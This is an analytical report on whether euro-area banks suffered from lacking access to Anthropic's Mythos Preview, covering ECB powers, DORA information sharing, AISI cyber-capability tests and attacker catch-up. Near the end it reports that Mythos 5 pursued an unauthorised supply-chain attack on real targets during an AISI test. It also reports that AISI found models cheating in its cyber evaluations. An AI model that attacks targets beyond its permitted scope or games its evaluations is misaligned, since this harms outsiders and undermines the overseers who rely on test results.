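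A euro-area bank planning its own repairs could use these figures to estimate how many people it would need. They would have been more useful earlier, since Moynihan spoke after his bank published its results on 14 October, about two weeks before euro-area banks had to send the ECB their action plans.

The industry body FS-ISAC has published more practical advice. It first issued recommendations in April, then revised them to reflect what it had learned from members with access to frontier models, meaning the most advanced AI models. FS-ISAC's *Updated Sector Risk Advisory* is open to anyone. Its recommendations include the following:

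- **Order of repairs.** Banks should patch external systems before internal ones. They should give more weight to flaws that outsiders can reach, even if these look hard to exploit and nobody has used them before. Standard severity scores alone are not enough.
- **Speed.** Banks should aim to make repairs within hours or days, depending on the risk. They should automate testing and approvals where possible, and put repairs ahead of less important updates and product launches.
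- **Control of AI tools.** A model should not hold passwords or carry out actions itself. Separate software should check its permissions, carry out approved actions and record the results.
- **Choice of model.** Procedures for testing and repair should work with models from different companies.

The recommendation on the choice of model is especially useful to a bank without Mythos, which can build and test its procedures with a model it already has and switch when a better one becomes available. A bank that had its procedures ready by August could have put Claude Security to use faster once Anthropic began running it on Mythos 5.

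Methods for sorting flaws are less useful to a bank that has found few of its own, but they still help with the growing number of patches from suppliers.

### What the ECB could demand

The ECB could have used its legal powers to learn some of what US banks had found, but it would have had trouble passing this on. The regulation governing its supervision, available on EUR-Lex, lets it require any bank established in the euro area to provide information it needs for its work, and the bank cannot refuse on grounds of professional secrecy. This covers the euro-area subsidiaries of US banks, so the ECB could ask one whether the group had tested its systems with Mythos Preview and what it had found.

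The power also extends to companies that do outsourced work for a bank. A parent bank in New York that runs the payment system of its Frankfurt subsidiary may count as such a company, in which case the ECB could ask it about flaws in that system. The ECB would have no obvious grounds for asking about a credit card system that serves only American customers, because it does not need that information to supervise the subsidiary.

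The ECB would also find it harder to enforce such a request in New York than in Frankfurt. Its powers to examine records and demand explanations in an investigation apply to people and companies in the countries that take part in its supervision, so it would probably have to rely on what the subsidiary knew or could obtain from its parent.

Strict secrecy rules apply to whatever the ECB learns. The European Union's *Directive 2013/36/EU* (2013) allows supervisors to disclose confidential information from banks only in summary or aggregate form, so that nobody can identify an individual bank. It makes exceptions for criminal cases and, in some circumstances, for failed banks. Supervisors may also exchange information with one another and with certain EU bodies. None of these exceptions would let the ECB give one bank's findings to a competitor. The Council of the European Union's text of DORA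 also includes a secrecy rule for information that authorities receive under it.

A summary could still be useful. The ECB could tell all the banks it supervises that several of them had found serious flaws in old remote-access software, or that repairs were taking more staff than expected. In her July letter, Buch promised to compare all the action plans and share the conclusions with the banks, which fits these rules. The ECB would have to be more careful with a summary of findings from the US subsidiaries alone. According to Pape, only four American groups are known to have received the July letter, so a specific finding could easily reveal its source.

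The ECB also does not appear to have the power to make a US subsidiary share its findings directly with competitors. It can order a bank to correct breaches of DORA, but a bank that keeps its findings to itself is not in breach. It can also require a bank to strengthen inadequate controls, but it would be hard to argue that a subsidiary's own defences were inadequate because it had not helped other banks with theirs.

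The ECB could also turn to the American authorities. The regulation allows it to make arrangements with supervisors outside the EU, but these create no legal obligations for the EU or its member states. The Federal Reserve seemed less inclined to press banks. Canepa reported that on 7 July, the day of Buch's letter, the Federal Reserve and the Bank of England took a softer tone in separate comments on the new models.

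### Voluntary exchange under DORA

Article 45 of DORA deals with sharing between banks. It says that financial firms "may exchange amongst themselves" information about cyber threats, according to Advisera's *Full Text of DORA Regulation*. The examples it gives are:

- indicators of compromise, which are traces that an intruder leaves behind
- the tactics and techniques that attackers use
- security alerts
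- tools for configuring systems

The article's list does not include newly found vulnerabilities, but it is not exhaustive. Sharing must aim to make financial firms more resilient, for example by helping them defend themselves or limit the effects of a threat. A warning about a flaw in a supplier's product would serve that purpose, as would advice on which systems to repair first.

The trusted communities in which banks exchange this information must also follow rules on personal data and competition. Their members decide who can join and can set out how public authorities and technology suppliers take part, so the maker of the fraud-checking product could join a discussion of its own flaw. Banks must tell their supervisor when they join or leave a sharing arrangement, so the ECB can find out which banks belong to one. Article 45 does not require them to report what they share there.

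An FS-ISAC page promoting membership says that the article "requires" European firms to share threat information. The law's wording does not support this, and Austria's financial regulator explains in FMA's *DORA* that the exchange is voluntary. FS-ISAC has a reason to present sharing as an obligation, since it offers membership as a way to comply.

FS-ISAC was nevertheless an obvious place for American and European banks to exchange findings. Its *Operating Rules* open membership to regulated financial firms and industry associations. Its *Sector Risk Advisory* had already urged members in April to work with other institutions and suppliers to find vulnerabilities, and to develop and test fixes before anyone disclosed the flaws. Such cooperation could help a euro-area bank sooner than a public patch would. It is compatible with responsible disclosure if the supplier agrees and the group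 is small enough to keep the flaw secret.

Apart from any competitive advantage, banks had practical reasons to be cautious about sharing findings. A report about a flaw in a bank's own system can help an attacker if it leaks before the bank has fixed the flaw. Even afterwards, it may reveal how the system works. Explaining findings to another bank also takes time, and the bank's best security staff were busy with repairs.

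For software that many banks use, a vulnerability report is also safest to share once a patch exists, but by then the patch itself provides most of the protection. A bank could share its findings freely after that point and still do little to make up for other banks' lack of access to the model.

### What US banks said and did

JPMorgan Chase's public remarks were mostly about the threat. Its chief financial officer, Jeremy Barnum, told analysts on 14 April that the latest models had drawn more attention to a problem the bank had long been dealing with, S&P Global reported. Anthropic's new terms allowed JPMorgan to share its findings with American community and regional banks, a possibility American Banker emphasised. Its article does not report that JPMorgan had done so, and it does not discuss European banks.

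Goldman Sachs came closest to endorsing the ECB's request. On 2 June, a week after the meeting, its chief executive David Solomon said it was important "that the information is shared more broadly" so that other companies and the economy could learn. He also stressed the need for guardrails, because open-source models could quickly do the same things, according to Reuters. Solomon did not mention European banks or say that Goldman Sachs had shared anything.

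Bank of America went further in July. Moynihan told Bloomberg Television that the bank was testing its systems with Mythos and sharing what it found with its peers, according to a Chinese-language article by 鲍. *美银CEO加入担忧行列，警告Mythos正威胁金融系统安全* paraphrases the remark about sharing instead of quoting it. Moynihan's account also supports the anonymous reports from April that the bank had the model.

The article does not identify the peers. Moynihan may have meant other large American banks, which face the same supervisors and had often received access at about the same time. He may also have meant the members of a body such as FS-ISAC, which would include some foreign banks. His remark is good evidence that banks were sharing findings, but weak evidence that any findings reached the euro area.

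No detailed public account of the 26 May meeting has appeared. The Next Web's *ECB tells eurozone banks to tighten cyber-security*, published the day after the meeting, describes the ECB's message but not what the US banks contributed.

No public record shows that a US bank shared its findings from Mythos with a euro-area bank, at the meeting or in the six months that followed. FS-ISAC's revised advisory comes closest to a published answer to the ECB's request, since European banks can read the lessons it draws from members with access. But it does not name those members or identify them as American, and it does not distinguish lessons from Mythos from those from other companies' models. It also does not mention the ECB.

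Some sharing may well have happened in private. The meeting was closed, and banks that exchange sensitive information through a trusted group have good reason not to advertise it. Secrecy rules would also have stopped the ECB from revealing what an individual bank had told it, but it could still have said in general terms that US banks had shared useful lessons, which might have encouraged others to do the same. Elderson could have said this in Zurich, and Buch in her July letter, but neither did. This makes it less likely that the US banks offered anything substantial at the meeting, though they could still have given general advice there or shared more later.

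## How much the lack of access mattered

If US banks shared little of what they learned, euro-area banks missed any findings that only Mythos Preview could have produced. How much that mattered depends on which flaws the model would have found in their systems that other tools would have missed, and on whether the banks could have fixed those flaws before an attacker found them.

### What the model found at US banks

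The best account of what Mythos found at US banks comes from anonymous sources. Reuters' *Anthropic's Mythos sends US banks rushing to plug cyber holes* (12 May 2026) cites one person with knowledge of the findings, who said Mythos was uncovering several hundred to thousands of vulnerabilities rated low to moderate. This figure is more relevant here than the larger totals Anthropic has published because it counts flaws at banks, but it is vague and could describe one bank or several together.

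Several sources said the model was expert at chaining lower-risk flaws into a high-risk one, which makes the low ratings less reassuring. Banks were fixing in days some flaws that they might previously have left for weeks, and two sources thought the extra work could force them to take systems offline more often.

Euro-area banks of similar size probably had similar flaws. But part of the pressure in New York was to replace software reaching the end of its support, and a bank doesn't need Mythos Preview to know it is running such software.

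Getting findings from the model also took work. Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike, one of the launch partners, told Reuters that his team spent "a solid entire weekend" working out how to use it before looking for bugs. Price was a further obstacle for smaller banks, since Mythos Preview cost five times as much per token as Opus 4.7, Anthropic's best widely available model at the time. Deutsche Bank or ING could have afforded that, but permission to use the model might have changed little for some of the smaller banks the ECB supervises.

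By early June, the roughly 50 initial Glasswing partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. This is the largest published figure, but only a small part of it concerns banks. Anthropic gave no separate figure for banks, and most of the partners it had named were technology companies.

Mozilla's 271 flaws were all in Firefox, and a single update fixed them for every user. For flaws like these, the lack of access did euro-area banks very little harm.

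The model found 271 flaws in Firefox, a browser that security researchers have examined for years, so it would probably find some in a transfer program that only a bank's staff have ever read. An outside attacker would usually have to search without the source code, and would probably find fewer flaws than the bank could, even with an equally good model.

### Tests by the UK's AI Security Institute

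The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) provides better evidence of how far ahead Mythos Preview was, because it ran the same tests on competing models and sells none of them. It used capture-the-flag tasks, in which a model has to find and exploit a weakness in a target system to retrieve hidden text, and cyber ranges, in which a model has to carry out a whole attack on a simulated network.

Mythos Preview succeeded at 73% of attempts on expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, published in April. No model could complete a task at that level before April 2025. Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete the main cyber range, "The Last Ones", which is the 32-step attack on a company network that the ESRB later cited.

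AISI later tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and a newer version of Mythos Preview. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* also includes results from a second range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates an attack on industrial equipment.

| Model | "The Last Ones": full completions | "The Last Ones": average steps, out of 32 | "Cooling Tower": full completions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | None | 16 | None |
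| Mythos Preview, April version | 3 of 10 | 22 | None |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | Not stated | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | Not stated | None |

Opus 4.6 is a rough guide to what a euro-area bank could use when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. On average it got halfway through the attack, six steps short of Mythos Preview. The gap was much larger in Anthropic's own Firefox experiment, where Opus 4.6 produced two working exploits and Mythos Preview produced 181. The size of the lead depended heavily on the task, but Mythos Preview was clearly ahead in both.

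Mythos Preview's lead over GPT-5.5 was small. The April version did as well as GPT-5.5 on "The Last Ones". The newer version completed it twice as often as GPT-5.5, but over only ten attempts. Two equally good models would differ by three or more completions by chance about a quarter of the time. The result on "Cooling Tower" is better evidence that the newer version was stronger.

On shorter tasks, both models were close to the limit of what AISI could measure. Six of its tasks would take a human expert eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, even with a tight limit on how much text it could process. GPT-5.5 completed five every time under the same text limit, and the sixth every time once AISI removed it.

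These scores are weaker evidence about attacks on a large bank. In the ranges, the attacker starts with a foothold inside a small network that nobody is defending, and the model is not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI therefore could not say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended system, and large banks monitor their networks. In July AISI also reported on its blog that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber evaluations, so some scores may be too high.

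Because the tests measure attacks and not code review, two models with similar scores could still find different flaws in a bank's own programs.

### When comparable models reached European banks

GPT-5.5 was generally available by 30 April, as the software developer Simon Willison (2026) pointed out when AISI published its results. That was 23 days after Mythos Preview was announced and almost four weeks before the ECB met with the banks. The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) made the same point in *OpenAI’s GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities* on 13 May, the day of Elderson's interview. He also linked to an analysis in which a smaller, cheaper model did just as well but needed more help from its user.

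Euro-area banks could already buy a model with similar test scores on the day Elderson regretted that they lacked Mythos Preview. This is the strongest evidence that the lack of access did limited harm.

However, the public version of GPT-5.5 may not have given banks the model's full benefit. OpenAI reserved a separate model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, for selected users, which suggests that the public version blocked or limited some security work. A bank that wanted to simulate attacks on itself may have needed OpenAI's approval, as it needed Anthropic's for Mythos Preview.

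OpenAI was much more willing to provide access. George Osborne, a former British finance minister who runs the company's work with governments, wrote to the European Commission and the member states to offer an "EU Cyber Action Plan". According to Payment Expert's *Anthropic briefs FSB as European banks remain locked out*, OpenAI then offered European banks GPT-5.5 to test their systems, analyse code and simulate attacks. The article, published on 19 May, describes the model as a close replacement for Mythos but doesn't name any bank that had accepted the offer.

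The French company Mistral was talking to European banks about a security model of its own, and HSBC and BNP Paribas were already customers for its other products. The Next Web's *The ECB is convening banks to fix the cybersecurity flaws* reported shortly before the 26 May meeting that the model was unfinished and had no release date. A European supplier would have addressed Theurer's worry about dependence on Washington, but banks could not use Mistral's model to search their code that spring.

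A euro-area bank waited about three weeks from 7 April for a comparable model if the public GPT-5.5 was good enough, and about six weeks if it needed OpenAI's offer. A bank that wanted a Mythos model waited about four months, until Anthropic began running Claude Security on Mythos 5. DORA's supplier checks would have lengthened each of these waits, as they would have with Mythos Preview.

### Whether more findings would have meant more repairs

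Anthropic's argument that repairs were now the bottleneck applies to banks too. If a bank already knows of more flaws than it can repair, a model that finds more may not make it safer.

Suppose a bank can confirm, repair and test 100 flaws a month. An older model finds 400 flaws in its programs, and Mythos Preview would find those and 600 more. Repairing the first 400 would take four months, so having Mythos Preview would not increase the number of repairs in that time, but it could change which flaws the bank repairs. If the ten most dangerous flaws are among the 600 that the older model missed, a bank without Mythos Preview would spend those four months repairing less dangerous ones.

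How much a bank gains from better findings depends on how well it can tell which ones are dangerous. Mythos Preview seems to have been especially useful here because it could show how several minor flaws combined into an attack.

The model could also help banks repair flaws faster. Anthropic reported in June that many Glasswing partners were using it to write patches and to check new software for flaws before release. In the example, a bank that repaired 200 flaws a month with the model's help would get through the most serious ones much sooner. People still had to test the patches, and Bank of America's use of 1,000 contractors suggests that even a bank with the model needed a lot of human labour.

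US banks' experience in May also suggests that findings can change how a bank works. Once they had a list of specific weaknesses in their own systems, they began patching in days. A security team can get money and permission for urgent repairs more easily with such a list than with a general warning from a supervisor. Euro-area banks received the warning in May and a deadline in July, but most of them would have needed another tool to produce the list.

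### What the ECB found at euro-area banks

Many of the weaknesses the ECB has described had little to do with Mythos Preview. After its first stress test on cyber risk, which covered 109 banks in 2024, the ECB saw "room for improvement", starting with how banks would keep their business running after a hack, according to Reuters' *ECB's cyber security test shows 'room for improvement' for banks* (2024).

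Banks had dealt with almost three-quarters of the findings by June 2026, which Elderson rightly presented as progress, but more than a quarter were still open nearly two years after the test. The findings concerned response and recovery, which banks can improve without a model that searches for flaws, so lack of access does not explain why that work was unfinished.

The ECB had also asked banks for faster repairs before Mythos Preview existed. In its 2025 review results, the ECB (2025) expected banks to "step up their efforts" to fix known weaknesses in their cyber resilience and their arrangements with outside suppliers.

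A year later, most banks still had such weaknesses. The ECB announced the results of its 2026 review on 19 November in *ECB keeps capital requirements broadly stable for 2027* (2026). *Sicurezza informatica banche* (2026), an article on the Italian site Finanza.com, reports that 92% of the 108 banks reviewed had shortcomings in digital security, management of outside suppliers or IT controls. Walker adds that nearly three-quarters of lenders received poor supervisory scores, presumably for this type of risk.

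The 92% figure combines three kinds of weakness, so even a bank with a well-defended network counts towards it if its oversight of one supplier falls short. The poor scores are more worrying because they reflect how serious supervisors thought the problems were. Neither figure measures how many unknown flaws a bank's software had, so neither shows what Mythos Preview would have found.

The ECB's results show that many euro-area banks had plenty of known problems to work on. A bank without a complete inventory of its systems would not have known where to use the model, and slow approval procedures would have delayed action on what the model found. Elderson noted that profits were strong enough to pay for more investment, so money was not the main obstacle for the larger banks.

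Banks in both the euro area and the United States had old systems and slow patching cycles, although the ECB does not review US parent banks. A few US banks had a better tool, Claude Mythos Preview, to help them catch up, so poor practice alone does not explain why euro-area banks were behind.

### How quickly attackers could catch up

The danger also depended on how soon attackers would get a comparable model. In May, the security company Palo Alto Networks warned that defenders had only three to five months, which would have run out between August and October.

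Open-weight models matter most here because anyone can download and run them, and the developer cannot watch for misuse or cut off criminals' access. In July AISI found that two of the best open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. If the four-to-seven-month gap applied to Mythos Preview, open-weight models would match it between August and November 2026.

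Some researchers thought this had already happened in June. They said GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, was on par with Mythos in some bug-finding scenarios, according to *Chinese AI is now on par with Anthropic in terms of cybersecurity* (2026). That article relays a Wall Street Journal report, and its headline is much broader than the researchers' claim. AISI's result is more reliable. AISI and its American counterpart also jointly tested another Chinese model, Kimi K3, and found that it still trailed the leading closed American models in July.

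On 16 November, the ECB published *Decoding the cyber-AI nexus* (2026), a special feature of its *Financial Stability Review*. Gardó, Klaus and colleagues combined records of past cyberattacks with AI models' scores on security tests and the cost of using them. They found that Chinese models had matched Mythos on simpler tests four months after its April release, according to EconoTimes' *ECB says AI could give cyberattackers an advantage over banks* (2026). On harder tests, only the most advanced models could compete. European models were improving more slowly than American or Chinese ones.

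Anthropic made Mythos 5 available through Claude Security in August, four months after April. A euro-area bank that had waited for a Mythos model would have started its search just as attackers gained comparable tools for simpler work. Starting with GPT-5.5 in May would have given it about three months' lead.

Gardó and colleagues listed unequal access to advanced models among the risks that even banks with strong cybersecurity face. Buch's July letter did not mention access. But Gardó and colleagues also described advantages that attackers would keep even if banks had access. Attackers can use cheap models for large volumes of simple work, while defenders have to pay for the most advanced ones, follow rules on how they use them, and make decisions more slowly because of regulation.

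The study also found that outsourcing could help banks. Large technology suppliers may have privileged access to the most advanced models and the skill to use them to protect their customers, EconoTimes reported. A bank that bought most of its software from such suppliers therefore lost less by not having Mythos Preview than one that ran many programs of its own. But much of this outsourcing goes to a few companies outside the EU, and an attack on one of them could affect many banks at once.

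### Evidence from actual attacks

The successful use of a Mythos-class model to attack a euro-area bank would be the most direct sign that the danger was real. Elderson did not attribute any attack to such a model in his speech, and neither did the ECB in its November findings, as EconoTimes reports them.

The November study breaks down the causes of the major incidents that euro-area banks had to report under DORA from the first quarter of 2025 to the third quarter of 2026. This period includes almost six months after the announcement of Mythos Preview. Malicious actions caused a relatively small share of the incidents, and most had limited impact. The ECB said that no cyber incident had yet become systemic in the euro-area banking system. Elderson had said in June that some attacks had disrupted payments or delayed services, and that a few had caused notable losses, but none had threatened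 the survival of a major bank.

These findings make it unlikely that AI-assisted attacks did great damage to euro-area banks before October, but they are much weaker evidence that no such attacks took place. A breakdown by cause separates malicious actions from other failures, but it doesn't identify the attacker's tools. An exploit written by a model may look the same as one written by a person. Lagarde likewise described attackers as anonymous and hard to trace in November, when she named AI-amplified cyber threats as her biggest immediate concern for global finance, according to EconoTimes' *Lagarde Says AI-Amplified Cyber Threat Is Her Biggest Concern for Finance* (2026).

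The records also have gaps. Banks report only incidents above certain thresholds, and DORA changed those thresholds in 2025, so Elderson warned against comparing the number of attacks with earlier years. The November study took its attack records from a database of publicly reported attacks that have a political dimension or involve critical infrastructure. The database leaves out many ransomware attacks motivated only by money, and recent attacks can take time to appear in it. Neither the banks' reports nor the database would include a September break-in that remained undetected.

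A Mythos model has attacked real targets at least once, though not on behalf of a criminal. During an AISI test, Mythos 5 pursued a supply-chain attack, which reaches its victims through software they rely on. Nobody had authorised this, and the model targeted real people and organisations outside the test. The incident shows that a bank running such a model on its own systems would have to contain it carefully.

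Even a confirmed attack would not settle how much the lack of access mattered. Suppose criminals used a downloaded model to break into a bank in Milan. If they got in through a server that was still unpatched a month after the patch became available, the bank needed faster procedures, and Mythos Preview would have made little difference. If they used an unknown flaw in a program the bank had written itself, investigators would have to run Mythos Preview on the old code to see whether it found the flaw, then judge whether GPT-5.5 would have found it too and whether the bank would have fixed it in time.
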